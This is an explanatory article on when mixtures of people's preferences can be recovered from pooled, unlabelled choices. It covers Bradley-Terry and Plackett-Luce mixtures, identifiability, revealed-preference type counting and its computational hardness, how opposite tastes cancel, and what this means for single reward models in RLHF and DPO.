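# Recovering individual preferences from pooled, unlabelled answers

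## What does it mean to recover people's preferences from pooled answers?

Preference data are records of choices, such as a voter's ranking of candidates, a shopper's choice of one product from a shelf, or a paid annotator's judgment of which of two chatbot replies is better. Pooled answers are preference data with no record of which person gave which answer, and many collections take this form. Statisticians and economists studied how far one can recover the separate preferences of the people behind pooled answers long before anyone trained a chatbot.

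Recovering people's preferences from pooled answers can mean finding which preferences exist in the group and what share of people hold each, or it can mean finding who gave each answer. Suppose a canteen asks visitors to choose between soup and salad on unsigned slips, and collects 700 slips for soup and 300 for salad. If every visitor wrote one slip and made no mistakes, the manager knows that 70% prefer soup and 30% prefer salad. But the manager can't tell who wrote each slip, because any of the 700 people who prefer soup could have written any of the 700 soup slips.

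But people make mistakes and change their minds from one day to the next. When answers can be partly random, even the first task becomes hard, and most of the theory is about that task.

### Value models, types and mixtures

A value model represents one person's choices by giving each option a numerical score. Economists call this score utility, and machine-learning researchers call it reward. If the person chooses without random error, they always pick the option with the higher score. Otherwise, the model must also include a formula for how often they pick it.

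For a two-way choice, an answer that picks one of two options, the usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It sets the log-odds of preferring A to B (the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B) equal to the difference of the two scores, r(A) − r(B). Solving for the probability gives

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

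The function σ is the logistic function. It turns any number into a probability: σ(0) is 0.5, large positive differences give values near 1, and σ(−z) is always 1 − σ(z). The same formula looks simpler in terms of strengths. Let the strength of an option be e raised to its score, and write a and b for the strengths of A and B. Then

P(A over B) = a / (a + b).

If options A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1, their scores are about 1.10, 0.69 and 0. The person picks A over C with probability 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, and the scores give the same probability, σ(1.10 − 0) ≈ 0.75.

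The Plackett-Luce model extends this to larger choice sets and to rankings. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, explain it with balls in an opaque bag. Each ball stands for an option. Someone takes the balls out one at a time, and the chance of taking a given ball is its strength divided by the total strength still in the bag. The order of drawing is the ranking. For three options,

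P(A, then B, then C) = a / (a + b + c) × b / (b + c).

If A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1, the order A, B, C has probability 3/6 × 2/3, or one in three. The first factor, 3/6, is the probability of choosing A when all three are on offer. The reverse order C, B, A has probability 1/6 × 2/5, or one in fifteen. The probabilities of the three orders that place A above B add up to 3/5, which is the Bradley-Terry probability for that pair, so the two models agree wherever both apply.

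A type is a group of people treated as sharing one value model. A mixture is a population described by several types together with the mixing weights, the share of answers that each type contributes. The probability of any pooled answer is then a weighted average. With two types and a weight w on the first,

P(A over B) = w × P₁(A over B) + (1 − w) × P₂(A over B).

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume a finite number of preference types. This is a simplification, and they concede that real preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum. They defend using types because the approximation is standard in psychometrics and economics and makes results easier to interpret.

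*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) considers a population of two types who choose between pairs drawn from five options. The first type supplies 30% of the answers, and for it the options have strengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The second supplies 70%, and for it the strengths are 1, 8, 9, 3 and 2. Five options make ten pairs, so the pool yields ten percentages. Zhang and colleagues used computer algebra to check that no other two Bradley-Terry types, whatever their shares, produce the same ten percentages. Someone who knew the percentages exactly could therefore work out both value models and both shares.

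That person still could not sort the answers. Consider a slip that prefers the fifth option to the second. The first type makes that choice with probability 5/7 and the second with probability 2/10. Weighted by the types' shares, these come to about 0.21 and 0.14, so roughly 60% of such slips come from the first type. The best guess about which type filled in a given slip is therefore wrong about 40% of the time, and the slip gives no information about which individual within that type filled it in.

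The same gap appears in mixture problems generally. Moitra and Valiant (2010), in *Settling the Polynomial Learnability of Mixtures of Gaussians*, study data drawn from several overlapping bell curves. Their algorithm estimates the curves and their weights to any desired accuracy. For assigning each data point to its curve, they guarantee only an error rate close to that of the best possible classifier, which also makes mistakes where the curves overlap.

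### Identifiability

The property that Zhang and colleagues verified for their five options has a formal definition. Let θ stand for everything unknown about the population, meaning the value model of every type and all the mixing weights, and let P_θ be the resulting probabilities of all possible observations. The model is identifiable if

P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ = θ′.

Preferences can be recovered from pooled answers only if populations with different parameters produce different distributions of observable data. If two different populations produce the same probabilities for everything the data can record, they are observationally equivalent, and no analysis of those data can distinguish them.

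Taken literally, the definition fails for every mixture, for two harmless reasons. The first is label switching. Swapping the labels of two types changes θ but leaves the population the same. Three types can be labelled in six ways, and r types in r! ways. *Bayesian Latent Class Regression with Interpretable Binary Profiles* (2025) calls this a trivial form of non-identifiability, and researchers generally count a mixture as identifiable if it is unique up to the order of its types. The second reason is that splitting one type into two identical halves also leaves the population the same, so Zhao and colleagues merge duplicates as well.

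The other harmless ambiguity is the scale of the scores. Strengths of 1 and 2 give the same odds as strengths of 10 and 20, because the formula uses only their ratio. On the log scale, multiplying all strengths by ten adds about 2.3 to every score and leaves the differences between scores unchanged. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that pairwise data identify only differences in reward. The scale therefore has to be fixed by convention. Zhang and colleagues set the strength of the first option to 1 within each type for two-way choices, and make the strengths sum to 1 for rankings. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) instead treats two reward functions as equal when they differ by a constant. These conventions don't affect comparisons between options within a type, but they do mean that a score of 5 in one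 type and 3 in another is no evidence that the first group cares more.

A third ambiguity, which no convention removes, is that different populations can produce the same pooled answers. Suppose half of the population chooses A over B with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. A then wins 60% of the time in the pool. The same happens if the two halves have probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, or if three quarters choose A with probability 0.7 and one quarter with probability 0.3. It also happens if everyone chooses A with probability 0.6, or if 60% always choose A and 40% never do. Any combination of weights and probabilities that averages to 0.6 fits, whether the population is united or sharply split. More answers about A and B would not distinguish these populations, because they would only confirm the 60%.

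Questions about other options can help, because the same few value models must then account for many percentages at once, but they do not always help. For example, if 60% of a population lean one way on some matter and 40% lean equally far the other way, their pooled answers to every two-way question can match those of a population in which 20% lean the first way, equally far, and 80% are indifferent.

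Counting equations and unknowns also can't settle whether preferences are recoverable. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, recall an example from the statistician Leo Goodman in which people of three types each answer four yes-or-no questions. The model has 14 unknowns: four probabilities for each type and two free weights. The answers have 15 free probabilities, more than the number of unknowns. But the distributions that the model can produce fill only 13 dimensions, one fewer than the number of unknowns, so a typical distribution fits infinitely many values of the unknowns.

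### Strict and generic identifiability

Allman and colleagues distinguish a strict and a generic form of identifiability. Strict identifiability requires uniqueness, apart from relabelling, for every possible population. Generic identifiability allows exceptions if they form a set of measure zero, just as a line has zero area in a plane. A population drawn from any smooth distribution over the parameters then has zero probability of being an exception.

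The weaker notion, generic identifiability, is useful because the strict one would rule out methods that seem to work. Biologists have long used mixture models of yes-or-no traits to sort bacteria into groups. These models are not strictly identifiable, but Allman and colleagues prove that they are generically identifiable with enough traits, which explains why the method rarely fails.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of an exception in preference data, restated here with canteen dishes. In one population, half of the visitors like both soup and salad, giving each a strength of 3, and the other half like neither, giving each a strength of 1/3. In a second population, half prefer soup, giving it 3 and salad 1/3, and the other half do the opposite. Every other dish has a strength of 1 for everyone. Under Bradley-Terry, both populations split evenly on every pair of dishes.

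Zhang and colleagues regard such cases as pathological and think it reasonable to assume them away. That is fair mathematically, because the example depends on groups of exactly equal size with exactly opposite tastes, but it is somewhat too optimistic in practice. Choice probabilities change smoothly with strengths and weights, so a population close to an exceptional one has almost the same percentages as a very different population. It may be identifiable in theory but impossible to identify from any realistic number of answers. A survey could also plausibly include evenly divided groups with opposed tastes.

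The statisticians Gormley and Murphy fitted a Plackett-Luce mixture with four types to rankings of five alternatives from an Irish election and interpreted the types as voting blocs. Zhao and colleagues later proved that a four-type mixture over five alternatives is not strictly identifiable, and their theorem on generic identifiability applies only to six or more alternatives. They object that a different set of blocs might fit the ballots equally well and that the interpretation needed an argument against this possibility, though they do not claim to have found such a set.

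### Enough data and a fast enough algorithm

Identifiability concerns exact probabilities. Allman and colleagues describe it as a prerequisite for statistical estimation, since no procedure can converge on the truth without it, though it does not guarantee that one will. Recovering the population in practice also requires enough answers to estimate the probabilities closely, and a way to compute the population from those estimates in reasonable time.

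Consistency is a partial guarantee of recovery. It means that the estimate approaches the truth as the number of rankings grows without limit, but it doesn't establish how many rankings are needed. Zhao and colleagues prove consistency for their method for two Plackett-Luce types. *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models* (2018) goes further for another family of models, in which each type has one central ranking and the answers scatter around it, by giving explicit bounds on data and running time. These bounds grow moderately with the number of options but steeply with the number of types, k, because they contain the inverse of the smallest mixing weight raised to a power of order k².

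That kind of growth can be unavoidable. Henry Teicher showed in the 1960s that mixtures of bell curves are identifiable up to relabelling. But Moitra and Valiant construct two mixtures of k curves each, with no negligible weights and no near-duplicate curves, that are very hard to distinguish. Their components differ clearly, yet their overall distributions lie within about e^(−k/30) of each other, so any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with k to tell them apart.

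Their paper also distinguishes recovering the components from matching the overall distribution, which is easier. A model can match the distribution closely even if it ignores a tiny component or merges two similar ones. A mixture fitted to preference data may therefore predict the pooled answers very well but contain the wrong types, so predictive accuracy on the pool is weak evidence that the types are real.

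### Kinds of preference data

Everything so far depends on what the data can record, because that determines which populations are observationally equivalent. Five kinds of data matter for the results that follow.

| Kind of data | One record | What it ties to a single person |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled two-way choices | Soup over salad | That one comparison |
| Choices from larger sets | Soup, out of soup, salad and pasta | Soup over salad and soup over pasta |
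| Rankings | Soup, then pasta, then salad | The whole order |
| Linked answers | Soup over salad and rice over pasta, from the same unnamed person | Every answer in the record |
| Fully labelled answers | Soup over salad, from a visitor of the first type | The answer and the type behind it |

Linked answers are two or more answers known to come from the same person, who may be anonymous. Rankings are similar. Zhang and colleagues point out that an ordering of n options contains n − 1 comparisons between neighbours, all from one person, whereas two comparisons from a pool may come from different types. If every answer is labelled with its type, there is no need to separate the types, and one can fit each type's value model on its own answers.

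*MoPLEx* (2026), a paper on training language models with Plackett-Luce mixtures, shows how much the answer format matters with an example of four candidate replies and two equal groups of people. One group ranks the replies A, B, C, D and the other B, A, D, C. If nobody makes errors, pooled two-way choices show an even split between A and B, an even split between C and D, and unanimous preference for A and B over C and D. Two equal groups with the rankings A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D would produce the same figures, so the pooled choices don't show whether the people who prefer A to B are the same people who prefer C to D. Asking for a favourite out of three or four replies does not help in this error-free case, because C and D never win against A or B. Full rankings would distinguish the two populations, as would linking each person's answer on A and B to their answer on C and D.

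### Human feedback and the single reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models to give answers that people like, also uses pooled two-way choices. Developers start with a model that has learned to imitate good answers, have it produce two replies to a prompt, and ask an annotator to mark the better one. They then fit a reward model, a value model for replies, by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely under Bradley-Terry. Finally, they adjust the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for straying far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. For the best language model under the same training goal, the reward of a reply is proportional to the logarithm of how much more probable the reply has become since the start of training, up to a term shared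 by all replies to the prompt. Developers can therefore use that logarithm in place of the score in the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the language model directly to the choices. Neither version contains a term for the annotator. Liu and colleagues note that the standard formula implicitly assumes that everyone who supplies labels shares one preference mechanism. This assumption keeps the method simple and cheap. Chidambaram and colleagues observe that training with several reward models is expensive, and that asking annotators to rate each reply on several qualities costs more than asking which reply is better.

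When the assumption is false, the fitted scores may not match anyone's preferences. In the population whose halves choose A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, the true score differences between A and B are about 2.20 and −0.85. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled 60% gives 0.41, which matches neither half's difference nor their average of 0.67. For Liu and colleagues, the first question is what to estimate (an average utility, a subgroup's utility or each person's own) and under what conditions sparse, conflicting comparisons can identify it.

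## How many people does a set of contradictory answers imply?

Conflicting answers are easiest to analyse if nobody makes mistakes. Assume that each person ranks the options without ties and always picks the highest-ranked option on offer. If no single ranking agrees with every answer in a pool, at least two people must have contributed to it. The smallest number of rankings that can account for all the answers depends only on which answers occur, not how often. A pool with 999 answers choosing soup over salad and one choosing salad over soup requires two rankings, as does an evenly split pool.

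### When one ranking is enough

We can draw the answers as a graph, with a point for each option and an arrow for each two-way choice, from the chosen option to the rejected one. A single ranking can account for all the answers if and only if the graph has no cycle, which is a route that follows the arrows back to its starting point. For example, a ranking that fit the answers A over B, B over C and C over A would have to put A above itself. The shortest possible cycle consists of two opposite answers about the same pair, such as soup over salad and salad over soup.

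If there is no cycle, a procedure called topological sorting finds a ranking that fits:

1. Find an option that no arrow points to, and put it next in the ranking.
2. Remove that option and all its arrows.
3. Repeat until no options remain.

Step 1 can fail only if the arrows form a cycle. If every remaining option had an arrow pointing to it, one could keep following arrows backwards and, because the number of options is finite, would eventually return to an option already passed. So the procedure either produces a ranking or proves that none exists. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of options and answers, so a computer can test millions of answers. Demuynck (2010), in *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior*, relies on the same fact, that any preferences without cycles can extend to a complete ranking, and traces it to a lemma that Szpilrajn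 published in 1930.

A set of answers that passes the test can fit more than one ranking. Suppose the slips are soup over salad, salad over pasta, and rice over pasta. Rice can go anywhere above pasta, so three rankings fit.

### Two people can account for any two-way choices

If the answers contain cycles, two people are always enough to explain them, however many options and answers there are, as long as each answer can be assigned to either person.

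Two people with opposite rankings can account for all the answers without either making a mistake. The first person can have any ranking of the options, and is assigned every answer that agrees with it. The second person has the reverse ranking and is assigned the rest. In each of those remaining answers, the chosen option is the lower of the two in the first ranking, so it is the higher in the reverse ranking, and the answer agrees with the second person's ranking.

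The proof works for any starting ranking, so it also shows that there are many ways to divide the answers. For example, there are eight ways to assign the three answers A over B, B over C and C over A to two people. Two of these fail because they give all three answers to one person, whose preferences would then form a cycle. The other six give three distinct splits, since swapping the two people doesn't change the split.

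| One person's answers | That person's ranking | The other person's answer | Rankings the other person could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | A, B, C | C over A | B, C, A; C, A, B; or C, B, A |
| B over C, C over A | B, C, A | A over B | A, B, C; A, C, B; or C, A, B |
| C over A, A over B | C, A, B | B over C | A, B, C; B, A, C; or B, C, A |

Some pairs of rankings appear in two rows, so only six different pairs of people could have given these answers. These pairs don't all have the same favourites. If the rankings are A, B, C and B, C, A, then neither person's favourite is C, but if they are A, B, C and C, A, B, then neither person's favourite is B.

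The number of splits grows very quickly with the number of options. Suppose the pool contains one answer for every pair of n options. Any two different rankings disagree about some pair, so they assign that pair's answer to different people. Only a ranking and its reverse produce the same split, with the two people swapped, so there are at least n!/2 splits. This gives three splits for three options, as in the table, and 1,814,400 for ten.

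Any pool of two-way choices can be split into at most two sets, each consistent with a single ranking, so we learn almost nothing from such a split about how many people answered. Even the answers of a thousand people with a thousand different rankings could be split this way. To learn more, we need data that restrict how the answers can be divided.

### Choices from larger menus

The proof for two-way choices fails when the menu is soup, salad and pasta, because each choice implies that the same person prefers one dish to both of the others. If someone picks the dish in the middle of the starting ranking, neither that ranking nor its reverse would lead to that choice. If three people choose from this menu and each picks a different dish, no two of them can share a ranking.

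Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, studied the smallest number of rankings needed to explain choices from menus of any size. They considered one person who chooses once from every possible menu and whose priorities may depend on the menu. In one of their examples, a diner picks chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking fits both choices, but two do. Perhaps the diner takes the frog's legs as a sign that the kitchen is good enough to trust with steak. The mathematics is the same however many people are involved, and Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, points out that the decision maker can equally well be a population.

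Kalai and colleagues require every choice to be the best option on its menu according to at least one of the rankings. With N options, N rankings are always enough, because each can put a different option first, and every choice then fits the ranking that puts it first. They show that N − 1 are enough if there is only one choice per menu. They take an option b that was not chosen from the full menu and, for every other option a, form a ranking with a first and b second. Any choice other than b fits the ranking that puts it first. A choice of b must come from a menu that lacks at least one option, x, so it fits the ranking with x first and b second.

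This bound of N − 1 rankings is usually the best possible when there are many options. Kalai and colleagues prove that the proportion of choice patterns needing fewer tends to zero as N grows, and their formula puts it below 0.2% for 20 options. But they count every possible pattern equally, as if someone with 20 options chose at random from each of roughly a million menus. Real choices are much more regular and come from far fewer menus, so we can infer little from this result about how many rankings they need.

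Liang gives a simple way to prove that a pool needs at least K rankings, which is to find K answers that choose K different options, all of which were available every time. Anyone who chose one of these options ranks it above the other K − 1, so no ranking can account for two of the answers. This method can't show that a pool of two-way choices needs more than two rankings, because each menu has only two options.

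### Answers that must stay together

Linked answers restrict the split in the same way as choices from larger menus do, even if each answer is a two-way choice.

Suppose three canteen visitors each answer two questions on one sheet. The first prefers soup to salad and rice to pasta. The second prefers salad to soup and tea to coffee. The third prefers pasta to rice and coffee to tea. Every two sheets contain opposite answers to one question, so the three visitors must have three different rankings. If the manager cut the sheets into six slips with one answer each, two rankings would again be enough. The same construction works for any number of visitors. K sheets with K − 1 answers each can require K rankings, if every two sheets contain opposite answers to a shared question.

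When every sheet contains a complete ranking, the minimum number of people is the number of different rankings in the pile. When sheets are partial, finding the minimum means grouping them so that no group's combined answers contain a cycle. Comparing sheets two at a time is not enough, because three sheets with the answers A over B, B over C and C over A are compatible in pairs but form a cycle together.

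### Purchases under budgets

Economists face a version of this problem with shopping data. A household that buys one basket of goods has passed over every other basket it could have afforded, so a single purchase gives infinitely many comparisons, all made by the same household.

Let p be the prices a household faces and q the basket it buys. If another basket q′ would have cost no more, so that p·q ≥ p·q′, the household has revealed that it likes q at least as much as q′. If q′ would have cost strictly less, the household has revealed that it strictly prefers q, assuming it would have liked more goods for the money left over. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids cycles of these preferences in which at least one is strict. *A Non-Parametric Approach to Heterogeneity Analysis* (Seror, 2025) restates Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem that a set of purchases satisfies GARP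 if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that always increases with more goods accounts for all of them. GARP is therefore the equivalent for purchases of the cycle test for two-way choices.

Suppose whole milk costs 2 a litre and skimmed milk costs 1, and a household buys two litres of whole milk for 4 when two litres of skimmed milk would have cost 2. Another household faces the opposite prices and buys two litres of skimmed milk for 4 when two litres of whole milk would have cost 2. Each household strictly prefers its own basket to the other's, so no single utility function fits both.

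Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, used this logic to count types. They divided households into groups so that the purchases within each group satisfy GARP, and put bounds on the smallest possible number of groups. Any such division gives an upper bound. CRAN's *Package 'revealedPrefs'*, a manual for the statistical language R, describes how to compute a lower bound by finding a set of purchases in which every pair violates GARP. Each purchase in the set needs its own group, so the number of groups must be at least the size of the set.

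Crawford and Pendakur applied the method to survey data with 500 observations and found that four or five types were enough to account for every purchase. Liang describes the data as the milk purchases of 500 Danish households and adds that no single utility function fits more than two thirds of the households.

Crawford and Pendakur note that five is a remarkably small number for 500 households, but Danish households may have more than five sets of tastes. Two households' purchases can directly contradict each other only if each household could have afforded the other's basket. If one household is much richer, or if both face similar prices, their purchases may be compatible even if their tastes are very different. The small number therefore partly reflects how little one purchase reveals about a household.

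The groups are not unique either, which can affect researchers' conclusions. Seror draws one purchase at random from the several recorded for each household, finds the largest group of households whose purchases satisfy GARP together, removes it, and repeats the search on the rest. He repeats this procedure with fresh draws and records how often each pair of households falls in the same group. Several groups can tie for the largest, so he tries three rules for choosing among them. In grocery data on 300 households, small families were more similar to one another under all three rules. But the effects of income and education were small and usually depended on the rule, so these data don't support a firm conclusion about whether either explains differences in taste.

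### How hard it is to find the minimum

Finding the smallest number of rankings that accounts for the answers is, in general, much harder than testing whether one ranking is enough, which is fast. Apesteguia and Ballester (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, proved that deciding whether a given number of rankings is enough is NP-complete when the data can cover any collection of menus. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, partly because it would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody has managed to solve quickly.

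Apesteguia and Ballester also show that the problem is equivalent to one about cycles in a graph, where an arrow runs from one menu to another if the option chosen from the first was available but rejected in the second. The minimum number of rankings is the smallest number of groups the menus can be divided into so that no group contains a cycle. Their earlier working paper, *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* (2007), includes a partial exception for data that contain exactly one choice from every possible menu. The running time then grows only moderately faster than a polynomial in the size of the data. This is little help in practice because such data are enormous, with more than 32,000 menus for just 15 options.

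Demuynck (2011), in *The computational complexity of rationalizing boundedly rational choice behavior*, proved that the problem is NP-complete for every fixed number of rankings from two upwards, so small numbers are no easier. The proof for two rankings, in the 2010 working paper, uses only menus of two and three options. The problem is trivial when every menu has two options, because two rankings are always enough, but adding menus of three makes it NP-complete.

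The proof translates a known NP-complete puzzle into choices. The puzzle consists of on-off switches and a list of groups of three switches, and the goal is to set the switches so that every group has at least one on and one off. For each switch, Demuynck creates two options, a and a′. One answer is a choice of a over a′, and another is a choice of a′ from a menu that also contains a. These two answers must go to different people, and the switch's setting determines who gets which. Further answers link each group to a cycle of three preferences, and the setting of each switch determines who gets one of the three. If all three switches had the same setting, one person would hold the entire cycle. Two people can therefore account for the answers exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

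These results concern the worst case, and many real data sets are manageable. Demuynck recommends integer programming, a standard technique for optimising over whole-number variables. Seror uses it to find his largest consistent groups, which is also a hard problem in general. Cosaert (2019), in *What Types are There?*, considers a simpler version with only pairwise contradictions. If a line joins every two observations that contradict each other, the minimum number of types in this version is the number of colours needed so that no line joins two observations of the same colour. Observations of the same colour can still form longer cycles, so the number of types needed to satisfy GARP can be higher.

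### Why the minimum is not an estimate

Even when computed exactly, the minimum is only a lower bound on the number of different rankings present, assuming that nobody makes mistakes. People who share a ranking always count as one type, and so do people with different rankings whose answers happen not to conflict. Any larger number of types, up to the number of people in the data, also fits, because a consistent group can be split into smaller groups that are each consistent. For the Danish milk purchases, every number from five to 500 fits.

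More data would not necessarily reveal how many people there are. Liang gives an example with three people whose rankings are A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, B, A. Suppose we observe every choice that each of them would make from every menu. The second person picks A whenever it is available, as the first does, and picks C over B, as the third does. The first and third rankings therefore account for every choice, and more data of this kind would not reveal the second. Liang proves that most sets of rankings produce the same choices as some other set, so we cannot recover them from unlabelled choices even when the choices contain no errors.

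The minimum can also be too high, because it counts rankings and a person's choices need not follow a single ranking. Kalai and colleagues consider someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, perhaps to avoid looking greedy. If rankings depend only on slice size, explaining this habit takes log₂ N of them, rounded up, where N is the number of slices. With 16 slices, this person would look like four people. Occasional mistakes also raise the minimum, and Liang calls it "extremely sensitive" to them. In the Danish data, the fifth type accounts for only eight of the 500 households, so it may reflect a few unusual purchases rather than a separate set of tastes.

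## What does one anonymous two-way choice per person reveal?

An alternative to counting rankings is to assume a formula for people's mistakes and look for every population that would produce the pooled percentages. Suppose each visitor to the canteen answers one two-way question on an unsigned slip, and so many visitors answer that the manager knows exactly what percentage chose each dish in every pair. The manager can work out the visitors' average taste, but often can't tell whether they disagree strongly or mostly don't care.

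### Tastes as weights on features

Giving every option its own score is impractical when there are many options, and a chatbot may never write the same reply twice. Researchers therefore often describe each option by a list of features, known numbers such as a dish's price and spiciness. For chatbot replies, Chidambaram and colleagues suggest relevance, informativeness and style as features. Each person has a taste weight for every feature, and their score for an option is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that person's weight for it. A visitor with weight 2 on spiciness and −1 on price gives a dish with spiciness 3 and price 4 a score of 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2.

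Only the differences between two options affect the choice. Write β for a person's taste weights, d for the feature differences between A and B, and β·d for the sum of those differences, each multiplied by its weight. Under Bradley-Terry, the person picks A with probability σ(β·d). If the weights vary over the population according to an unknown distribution f, the pooled probability is

P(d) = ∫ σ(β·d) f(β) dβ.

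The integral is a weighted average like the one for two types, except that there may be infinitely many types. It applies when people's tastes don't affect which question they receive. Economists call this model the random coefficients logit, and two studies of the American car market used it as early as 1980.

### Opposite tastes cancel

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that f is not identifiable in general. Suppose half of the population has taste weights β and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, −β. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the pooled probability is

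½ σ(β·d) + ½ (1 − σ(β·d)) = ½

for every pair of options. The result is the same whatever β is, so the pool can't distinguish two camps with violently opposed tastes from two camps with mildly opposed tastes.

Their proof stops at equal shares, but a little more algebra gives the general rule. The function σ(z) − ½ is odd, which means that reversing the sign of z reverses the sign of the result and changes nothing else. Someone with weights b therefore raises the percentage for an option above 50% by exactly as much as someone with weights −b lowers it. Combining each b with its opposite gives

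P(d) − ½ = ½ ∫ (σ(b·d) − ½) (f(b) − f(−b)) db.

The pooled answers depend on f only through the difference f(b) − f(−b). If we pair people whose tastes are exactly opposite until no more pairs are possible, the paired people split evenly on every question. Replacing them with any other symmetric group of the same size, meaning one in which every set of weights is as common as its opposite, would leave the pooled answers unchanged. The replacements could have stronger or weaker tastes, or they could all be indifferent, with every weight equal to zero.

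The people left unmatched are recoverable, at least from exact percentages. For small z, σ(z) equals ½ + z/4 − z³/48 + z⁵/480 and so on, with only odd powers of z after the constant. Averaging over the population gives

P(d) = ½ + E[β·d]/4 − E[(β·d)³]/48 + …,

where E denotes the population average. The percentages for small feature differences thus determine the average of β·d, the average of its cube, and the average of every other odd power. If no one's weights exceed some limit, these averages determine f(b) − f(−b) completely. But the average square never appears, and the variance of people's tastes depends on it.

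### The 60/40 example

Suppose the dishes differ only in spiciness. In population P, 60% of visitors have taste weight +1 and 40% have −1. In population Q, 20% have +1 and 80% have 0, so they choose at random. If dish A is spicier than dish B by d, the probability of choosing A is

in P: 0.6 σ(d) + 0.4 (1 − σ(d)) = 0.4 + 0.2 σ(d)

in Q: 0.2 σ(d) + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 + 0.2 σ(d).

| How much spicier A is | Choose A in P | Choose A in Q |
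|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| 2 | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| 4 | 59.6% | 59.6% |

In P, the 40% of visitors who dislike spice cancel out an equal number who like it, which leaves 20% who like it. The other 80% could be any group whose weights are symmetric around zero. The share of visitors who dislike spice could therefore be anything from zero to 40%, and their dislike could be ten times as strong as in P. The average weight is 0.2 in both P and Q, but the variance is 0.96 in P and 0.16 in Q.

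This ambiguity also arises when the population has more than two types. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve with average 0.5 and standard deviation 1. About 31% of visitors then have a negative weight, and each of them can be paired with a different visitor who has the opposite weight. These pairs make up about 62% of the population, and replacing everyone in them with indifferent people wouldn't change any of the percentages.

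Analysts often avoid the problem by assuming a particular shape for f, as Gautier and Kitamura (2009) note in *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models*. For a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s, the average cube is m³ + 3ms². Someone who assumes a bell curve can therefore solve for s, unless m is zero. But the spread they find depends on the assumed shape, since the same percentages fit many distributions with different spreads.

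Chidambaram and colleagues simulated a population with three artificial personalities, each a set of weights on five personality traits. The first two had exactly opposite weights and made up 30% of the population each, and the third made up the remaining 40%. Each simulated person answered one question about which of two phrases suited them better. The researchers then used an algorithm designed to find hidden types and train a separate language model for each. For each personality, they reported the accuracy of the model that fit it best.

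The results fit the cancellation argument, which implies that two-way choices should reveal the third personality but not the opposed pair. The models predicted the third personality's choices with 65.1% accuracy, but those of the opposed pair with only 51.5% and 55.0%, where guessing would give 50%. A single model trained on the whole pool did about as well, with 66.6% for the third personality and 53.2% and 51.2% for the pair. When the researchers supplied the true personality behind each answer, accuracy on the opposed pair rose to 76.0% and 77.3%.

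### When only one population fits

If nobody has an exact opposite, there is no matched group to replace, so only one distribution fits the answers. Under Bradley-Terry, exact opposites must have equally strong tastes, so people with weights +1 and −2 don't cancel completely. An indifferent person is their own opposite, so the distribution is unique only if nobody is indifferent either.

Econometricians found closely related conditions decades ago. Ichimura and Thompson (1993), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of a Binary Choice Model with Random Coefficients*, treated random error as one more taste weight and assumed no formula for it. *Adaptive estimation in the nonparametric random coefficients binary choice model* (2011) describes a model of this kind as more general than the usual logistic ones. In these models, a person chooses A if the weighted sum of the features is positive. Doubling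 all of a person's weights never changes their choice, so the data can reveal only the direction of the weights.

Ichimura and Thompson proved that if f can have any shape, it is never identifiable when people's weights point in every direction, with a density of at least some positive minimum everywhere. One can then add people in some directions and remove them in others without changing any percentage, as long as each direction gains or loses as many people as its opposite and the total stays the same.

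The journal version, Ichimura and Thompson (1998), shows that f is identifiable if all the directions lie in one half of the space. This means there is some feature, or weighted combination of features, that everyone values. Gautier and Kitamura use the same condition and suggest price as a natural case, since economists can often assume that nobody prefers to pay more. The analyst doesn't need to know in advance which feature or combination it is, and exact percentages can show that the condition is false. When the condition holds, f(b) equals f(b) − f(−b) wherever this difference is positive, and is zero elsewhere.

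The half-space condition guarantees that nobody has an exact opposite, but it is stronger than uniqueness requires. Suppose three types have weights of (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, −1) on spice and salt. No two of them are exact opposites, so only one distribution fits their pooled answers. But the three sets of weights add up to zero, so no combination of spice and salt can have positive value for all three types.

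A feature that everyone values can also help reveal disagreement about other features. In the 60/40 example, suppose every visitor also has a weight of +1 on money saved. Two visitors who disagree about spice are then no longer exact opposites, because they agree about money. Suppose one dish is spicier by 2 and cheaper by 2 than the other. In P, the 60% who like spice choose it with probability σ(4), or 98%, while the 40% who dislike spice choose it half of the time, because the saving offsets the spice. In Q, the 20% who like spice also choose it 98% of the time, but those indifferent to spice choose it with probability σ(2), or 88%, because it is cheaper. The pooled figures are 78.9% in P and 90.1% in Q, so this question can distinguish the two populations, which no question about spice alone could do.

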